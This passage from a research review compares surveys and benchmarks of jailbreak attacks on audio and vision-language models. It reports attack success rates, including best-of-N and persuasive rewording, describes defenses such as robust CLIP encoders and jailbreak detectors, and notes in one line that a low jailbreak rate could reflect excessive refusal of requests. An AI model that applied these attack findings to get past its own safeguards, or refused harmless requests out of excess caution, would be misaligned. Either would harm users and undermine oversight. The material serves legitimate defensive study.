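*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 246 harmful requests on 12 models, including two commercial models that are now old, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its summary of the results seems to have several column labels in the wrong order. For example, best-of-N is listed at 54.2% in the summary, but in the text it is among the attacks that exceed 60%. The table below uses the labels that fit the text and the detailed results.

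| Attack | Versions or rounds per request | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 1 | 21.5 |
| Nested story | 1 | 21.8 |
| Role-play template | 1 | 22.8 |
| Examples of harmful answers | 3 | 42.3 |
| Key word moved from text to speech | 1 | 45.4 |
| Ordinary audio edits | 18 | 54.2 |
| Best-of-N audio edits | 600 | 88.9 |
| Persuasive rewording | 40 | 90.4 |
| AdvWave, black-box version | Up to 30 | 96.2 |

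The three most successful attacks are the three with the most attempts, but rewording needed fewer attempts than editing the sound. Successful attacks took an average of 4.3 rounds with AdvWave and 12.7 with persuasive rewording, compared with 57.7 with best-of-N.

Peng and colleagues classify AdvWave as an attack that originates in audio, and they cite its near-perfect success as evidence that models are vulnerable to manipulated sound. But in the version that succeeded 96.2% of the time, GPT-4o rewrites the words of the request after each failure and software reads the new text aloud, which makes it a semantic attack in Feng's scheme. The white-box version does optimize the sound, and it succeeded 81.2% of the time on three models that had answered 29.0% of the plain requests. Optimized audio is therefore a serious threat, but the evidence for it is narrower than one would infer from the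 96.2% figure.

*JALMBench* also reports that changing the speaker's gender or accent, or the speech software, moved the average attack success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. Recordings by human speakers gave almost the same result as synthetic speech. Individual models varied much more. A British accent lowered SALMONN's rate from 38.6% to 19.1% and raised Spirit LM's from 27.2% to 39.8%. An attacker who can keep trying benefits from such variation even when it cancels out on average, so the small average effect is compatible with the high best-of-N rates.

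Models differ in how well their refusals carry over from text to speech. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones, while Qwen2-Audio's rates were nearly equal (6.9% and 7.3%). Peng and colleagues recommend converting speech into discrete tokens because GLM-4-Voice does this and its two rates are also close. But Qwen2-Audio has similar rates for text and speech without using discrete tokens, so the choice of encoder can't be the whole explanation.

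The three main audio studies have different baselines. Plain harmful requests succeeded 21.5% of the time in *JALMBench*, 7.1% in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, and never in the study by Gupta and colleagues, who had selected prompts that the model refused. The models, requests and judges also differed, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking of attacks.

### Audio and video in the general surveys

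General surveys cover little of the research on audio attacks, as the counts given earlier show. Jain and colleagues connect audio jailbreaks to the older research by claiming that audio encoders inherit the weaknesses of classifiers, and they cite Carlini and Wagner as support. But Carlini and Wagner attacked a speech recognizer to which they had full access, and listed transfer to other models as an open question. *SoK* later found that such attacks are unlikely to transfer. Olivier and colleagues' results would have supported the claim better, at least for encoders trained with self-supervised learning.

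Video receives even less attention. Jain and colleagues mostly count it together with images, and only four of the 65 works they cover specifically target it. They describe the coverage of audio and video as limited compared with images and text. The video attack by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar described earlier was an integrity attack, so it provides little evidence about whether a video could make a model answer a forbidden request.

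## Do the surveys judge defenses by the standards learned from image classifiers?

Researchers set strict rules for testing defenses after finding that most of the image classifier defenses they re-examined had failed. The rules require testing each defense against attacks adapted to it and stating the attacker's budget and access. Tests of jailbreak defenses also need to measure how often the model refuses benign requests, which serves the same purpose as measuring a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

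Ye and colleagues divide defenses into those that developers apply during training, such as adversarial fine-tuning, and those that protect a finished model by cleaning the input, adjusting the model's internal processing or checking the output. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* groups defenses for vision-language models by whether they change the prompt, evaluate the response or fine-tune the model.

### Training the encoder against perturbations

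Adversarial training comes from classifier research. Training an entire vision-language model this way from scratch would take too much data and computing power, so researchers usually retrain only the vision encoder and put it back into the existing model.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this with the objective

min over φ of Σₓ max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂², subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

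Here x is an ordinary image, z an altered version of it, φ₀ the original CLIP encoder and φ the new one. PGD searches for the z that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for x, and training then reduces that distance. This has the same structure as Mądry's adversarial training, but needs no labels because the original encoder supplies the target.

If training succeeds, the new encoder represents ordinary images almost as the old one did, so the connector and language model can stay unchanged. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to match altered images with the names of ImageNet's classes. This distorted the encoder's representations of other things, and LLaVA described even unaltered images less well. Schlarmann's training used about 0.2% of the computing power used to train the original CLIP.

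On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 74.5% with the original encoder and 0% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255. With an encoder trained against changes of that size, it scored 68.3% without an attack and 30.5% under attack. The researchers also tried to force LLaVA to output six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none with the retrained one. They ran this attack for 10,000 steps because 500 steps gave a much weaker test. But they overstate the result in their abstract when they call such attacks on users "no longer possible", since they tested only six sentences and small perturbations.

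Schlarmann and colleagues then ran the jailbreak attack by Qi and colleagues against LLaVA with each encoder. The table shows how many of 40 harmful prompts succeeded. Both retrained encoders had a training budget of 4/255.

| Perturbation budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

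The retrained encoders removed most of the increase caused by the attack. They had no effect on the 12 to 14 prompts that succeeded without an attack, because the success of those prompts depends on whether the language model refuses them.

The results at 32/255 look too good. A perturbation of 4/255 cut the same model's score on questions about images by more than half, so one eight times as large should be able to change the encoder's output drastically. The attack may have failed to find images that would fool the model. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness. They computed new images for each encoder, which is better than reusing old ones, but they didn't redesign the attack.

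The retrained encoder also stopped transferred attacks. Images made on another model, OpenFlamingo, reduced the quality score of LLaVA's captions from 115.5 to 25.5 with ordinary CLIP, but had no visible effect with the new encoder. However, the researchers prepared these images using ordinary CLIP, and an attacker who knew about the replacement could choose a different surrogate model.

### Adding captions

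In July 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, added a second term to the loss:

L = max(cos(φ(z), T(c⁻)) − cos(φ(z), T(c⁺)) + a, 0) + γ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

T is CLIP's text encoder, c⁺ is the caption that belongs to the image, and c⁻ is the wrong caption in the same batch that most resembles the altered image. The caption term is zero once the altered image's cosine similarity to its own caption exceeds its similarity to the wrong one by a margin a of 0.2. The other term is Schlarmann's objective, with a weight γ of 0.5. PGD searches within a budget of 4/255 for the image that maximizes the whole loss, and training changes the encoder to minimize that loss.

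The table compares the encoders after retraining on the same captioned photographs. The first three columns of numbers show average accuracy on 11 classification tests, and the last three show LLaVA's average accuracy on four sets of questions about images.

| Encoder | Classification, unaltered (%) | At 2/255 (%) | At 4/255 (%) | Questions, unaltered (%) | At 2/255 (%) | At 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
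| Original CLIP | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Robust CLIP | 58.3 | 37.7 | 21.6 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 23.6 |
| Dual fine-tuning | 57.4 | 38.9 | 23.0 | 47.5 | 30.1 | 24.5 |

The captions improved accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by slightly less. In the classification tests, the new encoder was 19 points less accurate than the original CLIP on unaltered pictures, and an attacker with a budget of 4/255 could still fool it on more than three quarters of them. Classifiers trained to be robust show a similar loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

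Wang, Zhang and colleagues say their method is the first to use descriptive captions in this kind of training. But *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), which they cite as an inspiration, used higher-quality text to guide adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP a year earlier.

Both studies follow the classifier rules fairly closely. They state the budget, give the attacker full access to the defended model, use strong attacks and report ordinary accuracy. But neither the accuracy tests nor the caption scores measure refusals of harmless requests, and the 2026 study includes no jailbreaks.

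### Why a robust encoder still reads the card

The training objectives don't train the encoder to ignore writing. A photographed card with the forbidden question on it is unperturbed, so it counts as an ordinary image x. Training keeps the new encoder's output for x close to that of the original CLIP, which can read text in images, so the better the training works, the more faithfully the encoder passes on the words. The perturbation budget covers pixel changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, while writing black letters on a white card changes some pixels by nearly 255. The caption term doesn't help either, because it rewards the encoder for conveying what a picture shows.

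Retraining the CLIP encoder makes it worse at reading text. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, LLaVA's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 45.3% with the original CLIP to 25.2% after dual fine-tuning. A model that misreads more text may comply with fewer typographic attacks, but it is no more likely to refuse the requests it reads correctly.

### Cleaning, detecting, retraining and filtering

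Input purification is meant to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the encoder, for instance by compressing or slightly blurring the picture. It can disrupt the perturbation if the attacker didn't account for this cleaning step, but similar defenses for classifiers failed once attackers did. Purification also has to leave writing legible so that the model can still read documents, so it can't be expected to stop a typographic attack.

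A more drastic method, ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), converts an image's content into text so that the language model's original safety training can take effect. This directly addresses the gap between typed and pictured requests, but *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* lists ECSO under response evaluation.

Detection methods try to recognize an attack and block it. JailGuard alters the input in many ways and compares the model's answers, on the theory that the alterations disrupt attacks more than ordinary requests. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* describes it as better than existing mainstream defenses. It did much less well in later tests by Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. They measured the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is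 perfect. Across five attacks, JailGuard averaged 0.73 on LLaVA, 0.74 on CogVLM and only 0.53 on Qwen2.5-VL.

At each layer of the model, Liang and colleagues' own detector uses a simple classifier to estimate how strongly the model's internal activity resembles its activity for unsafe requests. A second network learns the usual pattern of these estimates across layers for harmless inputs and flags inputs that depart from it. The researchers trained the detector without any jailbreaks, and it still scored at least 0.9997 on all five attacks and all three models.

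That result shows that the detector generalizes to unseen attacks, which many detectors fail to do. But the test wasn't an adaptive evaluation, because the five attacks were designed to fool the model, not the detector. Work on image classifiers gives reason for caution, since later attacks defeated similar detectors of adversarial images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections in language models.

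Even a good detector can be impractical when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches every attack but flags 1% of harmless requests, and one request in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 999, or about ten false alarms for every attack.

Safety fine-tuning with images trains the model itself to respond better. DRESS, for example, trains the model on written criticism of its answers and suggestions for improving them. The main uncertainty is whether such training protects against attacks missing from the training data. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* also puts AdaShield and JailBreakV-28K in this group, though neither belongs there. AdaShield adds an automatically refined defensive prompt and, by the survey's own description, requires no fine-tuning, while JailBreakV-28K is a benchmark. The survey's discussion of defenses for vision-language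 models leaves out adversarially trained encoders, the defense most closely tied to classifier research.

An output filter, such as the safety model Llama Guard, checks the answer before the user sees it. This helps because a forbidden answer looks much the same whether the request came through typed words, a perturbed photograph or a recording. However, the filter may miss harmful answers or block harmless ones, and attackers can try to evade it too.

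### Are jailbreaks harder to test than misclassification?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks against language models faces problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in earlier research on classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the change to the input is small and the label is wrong, and anyone can check both conditions. It is harder to judge whether a jailbreak succeeds, because the output must be harmful and "harmful" has no formal definition.

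Classifier research also limits how much an attacker can change an image, but jailbreaks have no equally natural limit. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog trivially changes the label, so classifier researchers required the two images to look alike. A jailbreak is different because a model should never give certain answers, whatever the input. Jailbreak researchers therefore let attackers do almost anything, which makes it difficult to compare attacks or prove that a defense works.

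Rando and colleagues add that searching for the strongest attack is much harder with language models, and that people still find better jailbreaks than automated methods do. They are writing about text, and this part of their argument applies less well to images, because an attacker with full access can compute gradients for every pixel. Someone testing an encoder or an image detector can therefore use the old gradient-based methods. Deciding whether an answer is harmful is still difficult.

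The paper considers several objections to its own argument. One is that researchers are finally working on the real problem, since small pixel changes were always a simplified substitute for what attackers do. Another is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than misclassification, because a classifier must recognize guacamole only when it is there, while a safe model just has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never output.

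Several imperfect safeguards may also be good enough together, or newer models may already be harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that layered safeguards protect users and that average resistance may have improved. But complicated, secret systems are difficult to test, and most models still fail under a sufficiently strong attack. Whether these failures show a lack of progress depends on the purpose of the defense. A company may be satisfied if attacks become rare and difficult, but a single success can matter if the information is dangerous enough.

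*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a classifier-era guide, also begins with the reasons for evaluating a defense and lists protection against a real adversary among the common ones. Rando and colleagues want papers to state whether they study real-world security or try to advance scientific understanding, and recommend narrow, well-defined problems for the latter. Robustness of an encoder within a fixed budget is such a problem. A survey can also record the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the judge even when goals are fuzzy.

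### The same answers under different judges

Suppose visitors make 100 attempts to get the museum's assistant to reveal the treasure hunt's solution. It refuses 40 times, describes the picture or responds with nonsense 20 times, gives a vague hint 15 times and reveals the solution 25 times. A judge that counts any response without the usual refusal words as a success finds 60 successes. One that counts any relevant information finds 40, and one that requires a usable answer finds 25. A classifier trained to detect offensive language might find none.

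Keyword judges were common in early work, and some later judges still count any answer that isn't a refusal as a jailbreak, which is one reason Niu's reported transfer rates were unconvincing. This overcounting can be worse for images because models sometimes misread them. In *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models misunderstood 4.1% of requests written in images and 0.4% of typed ones. A keyword judge could count many of those misunderstandings as jailbreaks.

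Classifiers such as Perspective API and Detoxify score text for abuse, threats and similar content. They suit attacks that elicit insults, like the first sentences in Qi's experiments, but they can miss calm instructions for committing fraud, which may contain no toxic language.

A language model can apply more detailed rules. *MMJailBench* used GPT-5 to score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only answers with usable harmful help (4 or 5) as successes. GPT-5 was told to ignore disclaimers and fictional framing when an answer contained the harmful information. Its scores had an agreement of 0.97 with those of human experts, where 1 is perfect, and the overall success rate based on its scores differed from theirs by only 0.3 points. This is good evidence that such judges can be reliable, at least for answers that nobody has designed to fool them.

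GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it had the lowest attack success rate. The published agreement figures aren't broken down by model, so they don't rule out that GPT-5 judged its own answers more leniently than other models' answers. The benchmark's cheaper judge can't be used to check this because it was trained on GPT-5's labels.

People are a better standard, but they also make mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would work. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* helpfully distinguishes jailbreaks from hallucinations, which can look dangerous but contain useless information. It recommends BABYBLUE, which first checks whether an answer is harmful, then whether it is coherent and relevant, and finally whether its instructions and facts are correct.

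The choice of judge can also favor a particular defense. If an output filter uses the same model and rules as the judge, it removes the answers that the judge would have counted as successful attacks. The measured success rate is then close to zero, even if both miss many harmful answers.

### What four surveys record

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* applies none of the standards learned from image classifiers to defenses for vision-language models. It doesn't mention whether anyone tested JailGuard, ECSO, DRESS or AdaShield with attacks designed for them. For text, it cites a study in which attackers had difficulty adapting to simple defenses because optimizing text takes so much computing power. Images are much easier to optimize, so that reason doesn't apply to them. The survey also repeats without comment the claim that one text defense is "unbreachable".

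The survey's measures for attacks on vision-language models don't include a perturbation budget, a level of access or a number of attempts, though its measures for text-only models include queries and time. Its "clean metric" compares a model's descriptions of ordinary images with reference descriptions, much as classifier research tracks accuracy on unaltered images. But a model could score well on this metric and still refuse many harmless requests. One of the six benchmarks the survey lists contains harmless requests, but the survey defines no measure of how often models refuse them.

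Feng and colleagues do better in their audio experiment. They used fixed requests, stated the number of attempts and counted refusals of harmless requests. But they used the same attacks before and after adding a defense, so their results don't show how well the defenses would work against an attacker who had prepared for them.

Ye and colleagues label every attack with the access it needs and name the models attacked, but their summary omits budgets and numbers of attempts. They also compared Janus-Pro with older results for LLaVA, but the two sets of results came from different judges. Jain and colleagues label access too, but their results column mixes different measures, so its entries can't be compared under equal conditions.

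| Survey | Adaptive tests of defenses | Conditions for comparing results | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* | Not reported for image defenses | Not fixed | Not counted |
| Feng and colleagues | Not in their experiment | Fixed requests and stated attempts | Counted |
| Ye and colleagues | – | Access labeled, budgets not listed | – |
| Jain and colleagues | – | Access labeled, measures mixed | – |

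(A dash means that this comparison doesn't cover that point.) The surveys also disagree about whether *JailbreakZoo* covers the evaluation of jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues say it does, while *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* marks it as lacking evaluation methods.

### Sixteen models, one set of requests

*MMJailBench*, published in August 2026, shows why results from different models shouldn't be pooled. It combines 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing a request, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instructions (typed text or writing in an image), for a total of 16,320 tests on each of 16 models. Because the tests cover every combination, researchers can change one factor while holding the others fixed.

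The table shows half of the models. The last two columns give the success rates for the least and most effective framings on each model.

| Model | Average success (%) | Least effective framing (%) | Most effective framing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.17 | 0.00 | 8.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96 | 0.00 | 32.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.84 | 13.49 | 29.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.50 | 3.20 | 62.87 |
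| InternVL3-8B | 49.12 | 0.07 | 88.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.48 | 0.66 | 91.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.02 | 40.11 | 82.72 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.38 | 33.71 | 96.29 |

Wording affected the success rate far more than pictures did. Averaged over the models, the most effective framing succeeded more often than the least effective by over 40 percentage points. Relevant pictures raised the success rate from 34.8% without a picture to between 43.2% and 47.7%, and images of authorization documents raised it most. Blank images, noise and nature photographs added at most 2.2 points, which suggests that the large effect of a blank image in Wei's tests on LLaVA isn't typical.

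Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the same instructions written in an image. Excluding misunderstood requests hardly changed the gap. This fits Gong's finding that moving a question into an image was not enough for FigStep to work.

*MMJailBench* includes no optimized perturbations or added defenses. It also includes no harmless requests, so GPT-5's 2.17% could partly reflect excessive caution.

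The spread from 2.17% to 78.38% means an average over several models depends heavily on which ones researchers chose. On the same requests, the four most vulnerable models in the benchmark average about 70% and the four least vulnerable about 15%. In Ye and colleagues' list of 28 attacks on finished models, 18 entries name LLaVA as a target and only five name a commercial model. A success rate pooled from such studies mainly reflects LLaVA and other open models of its time.

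Newer and commercial models aren't always safer, so readers can't correct for this by looking at a model's age or whether it is commercial. GLM-4.6V did worse than the older GLM-4.1V, and the commercial Qwen3-VL-Plus did much worse than the small, open Qwen3-VL-8B. The ranking of attacks also changes from model to model. Asking the model to play a system role almost never worked on InternVL3-8B but succeeded 80% of the time on GLM-4.6V. A survey therefore needs to list the target model and the success rate on that model without the attack beside each result, not just an average across models.

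## Do the surveys treat the attacks as a continuation of old results or as something new?

Most of the surveys treat the attack methods as old and the jailbreaks as new. They take algorithms from research on image classifiers but make much less use of its findings about causes and defenses. Chiyu Zhang and colleagues argue most openly for continuity, calling attacks on vision-language models "an extension of traditional attacks". Ye and colleagues instead have a section on "Unique Vulnerabilities of LVLMs" (large vision-language models).

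A survey can connect the new attacks to older research in four increasingly demanding ways. It can cite the older work, present the old methods as tools, use old findings to explain or predict new ones, or hold new defenses to the old standards.

| Survey | Cites older work | Old methods as tools | Old findings explain or predict | Old standards for defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
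| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly, for transfer | No |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly, for future benchmarks |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for encoders | – |
| *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* | – | – | No, names other causes | Not for image defenses |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |

(A dash means that this comparison doesn't cover that point. "Liu" here is Daizong Liu.)

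### What the surveys cite

Eight papers described earlier cover most of what a survey would need from the older research. They include the discovery of adversarial examples, the two standard attack algorithms, the attack on speech recognition, the typographic attack on CLIP, one theory of the cause, and two studies of failed defenses. The next table shows which of these papers each of four surveys cites, along with the date of the survey version checked.

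| Older work | Liu, July 2024 | Ye, February 2025 | Zhang, May 2025 | Jain, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, discovery | No | No | Yes | – |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, fast gradient sign method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD and adversarial training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carlini and Wagner, audio | No | No | No | Yes |
| Athalye and colleagues, obfuscated gradients | No | No | No | – |
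| Ilyas and colleagues, predictive features | No | No | No | – |
| Tramèr and colleagues, adaptive attacks | No | No | No | – |
| Goh and colleagues, typographic attacks | No | No | No | – |

All four surveys cite the two papers that supplied the standard algorithms for computing adversarial perturbations. The first three omit the studies of failed defenses, as well as the theory that adversarial examples exploit predictive features, so their readers don't learn why so many defenses against perturbations failed.

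Author names alone are misleading, because the surveys sometimes cite the same researchers for different papers. Zhang and colleagues cite Athalye, Ilyas and Tramèr, but for other work, such as Athalye's paper on physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Liu and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner for a 2017 attack on image classifiers, not for their work on audio. Zhang's list of 388 references includes the defense that randomly resized and padded images, but not the study in which Athalye's team reduced that defense's accuracy to zero.

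Omitting Goh's work makes typographic attacks look newer than they are. The surveys by Liu, Ye and Zhang all discuss a 2024 attack that uses misleading words to make vision-language models misidentify objects, much as the handwritten note made CLIP classify an object as an iPod. None traces the idea to CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue most strongly for continuity, but they miss this clear example of it and describe typography as a way to create attacks "specific to LVLMs".

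A citation also doesn't show that a survey used the cited work. Liu and colleagues cite Goodfellow's paper once for the fast gradient sign method and once for social engineering, which the paper doesn't discuss. Jain and colleagues cite a 2014 work by Goodfellow for the claim that the complexity of large language models creates "novel and intricate vulnerabilities", but the work predates those models. If it is the paper on adversarial examples, it argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear models.

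### Old methods in a new formula

Liu and colleagues present three attacks on classifiers as the main white-box tools: the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the 2017 Carlini–Wagner attack. The last of these searches for a very small change that still achieves the attacker's goal. For black-box attacks, they list older methods that estimate a gradient by submitting slightly different images and comparing the results. Zhang and colleagues name five classic white-box algorithms that researchers have applied to vision-language models.

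Zhang and colleagues also write the old and new attacks in almost the same form. In a targeted attack on a classifier M, the attacker solves

minimize over δ: L(M(I + δ), Y)

where I is the image, δ the change, Y the label the attacker wants and L the distance between the output and that label. For a vision-language model, this becomes

minimize over δ_I and δ_T: L(M(I′, T′), T*)

where I′ and T′ are the image and the typed text after the changes δ_I and δ_T, and T* is the text the attacker wants.

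One difference is that the attacker can now change the typed text as well. The other is that T* can be either a particular sentence or any text of a certain kind, such as a harmful answer. The second difference is important because it is why attackers optimize a substitute, such as an agreeable opening, and why researchers need a judge.

The formula also covers attacks in which the attacker doesn't minimize a loss. For example, a visitor who photographs a handwritten card for the museum's assistant has changed the image and the text, but hasn't calculated a loss or searched for a better card. This attack can be described as an optimization problem, but that description doesn't help explain why the attack works.

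Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two main differences from traditional attacks. Attackers have more techniques, including coordinated changes to images and text, and more purposes, because vision-language models do much more than classify. Zhang and colleagues' scheme has four techniques: adversarial perturbation, putting words into images, rewriting the prompt and generating pictures from text. They link only the first to traditional attacks, so "extension" describes it much better than the other three.

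Their definition of an attack is also a problem. They group jailbreaks with adversarial attacks because both use carefully designed inputs to make a model produce incorrect outputs, yet they define a jailbreak as getting a model to answer a prohibited question correctly. They partly resolve this by distinguishing errors of "yes or no" from errors of "right or wrong". Calling a cat a dog is the first kind of error, and giving accurate instructions for a crime is the second. Research on classifiers dealt almost entirely with the first kind.

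### Do the old findings explain the new attacks?

Zhang and colleagues observe that vision-language models are vulnerable even though earlier research gave three reasons to expect them to be robust. The models are very large, they learn from huge amounts of data, and many have been through "robust training". This term covers safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's preferences between answers.

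The third reason misapplies the older results. Goodfellow and Mądry found that networks trained on adversarial examples became more robust. Ordinary safety fine-tuning and RLHF teach a model which answers people prefer, without searching for adversarial examples, so the older results give no reason to expect these methods to protect a model against perturbed images.

The argument from size is also weaker than it seems. Mądry's networks needed enough capacity to benefit from adversarial training, but that doesn't mean capacity protects a network without such training. Szegedy and colleagues had already tested a network with about a billion parameters and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Together, the older findings would lead one to expect large models to be vulnerable.

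Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the vulnerability. Language models learn to predict the next word, which isn't the same as learning to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and their training data contains biased and toxic material. These are plausible reasons why a model can produce harmful text, but they apply equally to models that take only text. They also review theories that adversarial examples result from linearity, steep gradients near decision boundaries and reliance on high-frequency detail, but don't use any of these to explain why a perturbed image can jailbreak a model. They do return to the theory that training data leaves blind spots, but only as a reason to expect larger datasets to make models more robust.

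The surveys make better use of older work on universal perturbations, and they add two related categories. "Cross-prompt" images keep working when the typed request changes, and "cross-corpus" images are optimized on a whole collection of harmful sentences. Qi's jailbreak image belongs in the second category, which makes its similarity to Moosavi-Dezfooli's perturbations clear. In both cases, the attacker optimizes over many examples in the hope that the result will work on new ones.

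The surveys' predictions about transfer were less accurate. Liu and colleagues recommend making adversarial images on several models at once and adapting methods that improve transfer between image models. That advice suits images that cause wrong descriptions, but in the same month Schaeffer and colleagues reported that using several models didn't make jailbreak images transfer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transfer may be easier because most of these models use the same basic architecture, the transformer, though they also call transfer a fundamental challenge. They published this version of their survey ten months after Schaeffer's result, but neither they nor Ye and colleagues cite that result.

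Jain and colleagues use the older findings most directly in their argument about inherited weaknesses. But the encoder is only one of five components they examine. The other four are the mechanism that combines inputs, the attention mechanism that decides how much weight each part gets, the shared representation of the inputs, and the decoder that follows instructions and writes the answer. The survey explains the weaknesses of these four mainly by how multimodal models work.

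Their claim about inheritance also goes further than the sources they cite. They say that adversarial examples made for standard image classifiers can fool a multimodal model's encoder, and cite Goodfellow's 2014 paper, which tested small classifiers and predates CLIP. The attacks on Bard and other vision-language models are better evidence that encoders are vulnerable, but the attackers made those images on modern encoders or vision-language models. These attacks show that encoders have the same type of weakness as older classifiers, but not that old adversarial examples still work on them.

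*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* attributes jailbreaks to training data, linguistic ambiguity and generative uncertainty, all of which can affect a text-only model. These may help explain why a disguised or reworded request succeeds, but linguistic ambiguity can't explain why changing pixels by 4 out of 255 makes a model answer a request it had refused.

### Old names for new defenses

Zhang and colleagues again use "adversarial training" loosely when they discuss defenses. They describe three projects as "adversarial" fine-tuning, including DRESS, which trains a model on written criticism of its answers. Such fine-tuning is useful safety training, but it doesn't search for worst-case inputs. A reader who knows the classifier literature might wrongly assume that these models were trained on perturbed images.

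The survey includes methods that derive more directly from adversarial training, such as one that adjusts a small set of added weights. It omits *Robust CLIP*, in which Schlarmann's team adapted Mądry's method to the vision encoder, although that paper was published more than a year before this version of the survey. Ye and colleagues, who emphasize what is unique about vision-language models, cite *Robust CLIP* and two later papers on robust encoders.

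Zhang and colleagues also repeat a finding that image-generating models can "effectively purify" jailbreak images. They don't say whether the attacker knew about this step, though a classifier researcher would have learned to ask that early on. Liu and colleagues' table of ten defenses gives the type and main idea of each, but not which attack it is meant to stop or how well it worked.

Liu and colleagues propose automated tests that regularly expose models to the latest known attacks. These would catch familiar weaknesses, but Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that testing a defense properly requires a new attack designed for it. Ye and colleagues ask for benchmarks with realistic assumptions about attackers, in the spirit of the older standards. They also want to measure "resilience against adaptive defenses", whereas classifier researchers had asked for the reverse, defenses that withstand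 adaptive attacks.

### The dispute between Ye and Zhang

Ye and colleagues write that Zhang's survey "fails to address the unique multimodal security challenges associated with LVLMs". They say its focus on vision tasks is too narrow for modern multimodal models.

Ye and colleagues' criticism is too harsh about the survey's coverage. The May 2025 version has a long section on vision-language models, which covers attacks that combine images and text, benchmarks, judges and defenses. They published their criticism in February 2025, so they can only have read an earlier version. But according to its abstract, an October 2024 supplement to Zhang's survey already covers attacks on vision-language models and explains how they relate to traditional ones.

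The criticism is fairer when applied to the survey's explanations. Zhang and colleagues say that images give attackers more options, but neither of the two main causes they name involves images. They don't discuss how training a language model to handle images can weaken its refusals, which Ye and colleagues count as one of the two unique vulnerabilities.

The other vulnerability that Ye and colleagues call unique is the image input, which is continuous and high-dimensional. Such input is new for language models, but every image classifier in the previous decade had it too. Ye and colleagues add that developers often leave the vision encoder unchanged while they train the rest of the model, so the encoder has no defense against adversarial images. This is close to Jain's argument about inherited weaknesses, although Ye and colleagues list it under unique vulnerabilities.

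The two surveys are partly making different comparisons, both legitimate, so "new" means something different in each. Ye and colleagues compare a vision-language model with a text-only language model, and the image stands out. Zhang and colleagues compare it with an image classifier, and the text and the wider range of tasks stand out.

Both sides also draw heavily on the same paper, the 2023 jailbreak study by Qi and colleagues. Qi and colleagues argued that the attack came from classifier research and that images gave it a new way to reach a language model. Zhang and colleagues credit the study, in both their introduction and conclusion, with the idea that adversarial attacks are moving from classification to broader uses of language models. Ye's argument about continuous inputs closely follows the study's wording.

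### The case for continuity

The best argument for continuity is that older results correctly predicted much of what happened with jailbreaks. The next table compares six findings about classifiers with the jailbreak evidence described earlier.

| Finding about classifiers | Evidence on jailbreaks | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A small change can control the output | Changes of 4/255 raised LLaVA's jailbreak rate from 4% to 76% | Yes |
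| One perturbation can work on many inputs | Qi's image worked for many kinds of request | Yes |
| A failed attack is weak evidence of safety | Text optimizers failed on Vicuna before GCG succeeded against similar models | Yes |
| Adversarial training helps but lowers ordinary accuracy | *Robust CLIP* had both effects | Yes, with preliminary jailbreak tests |
| A larger budget should not reduce success | Removing the limit lowered the rate on LLaVA from about 90% to 64% | Not always |
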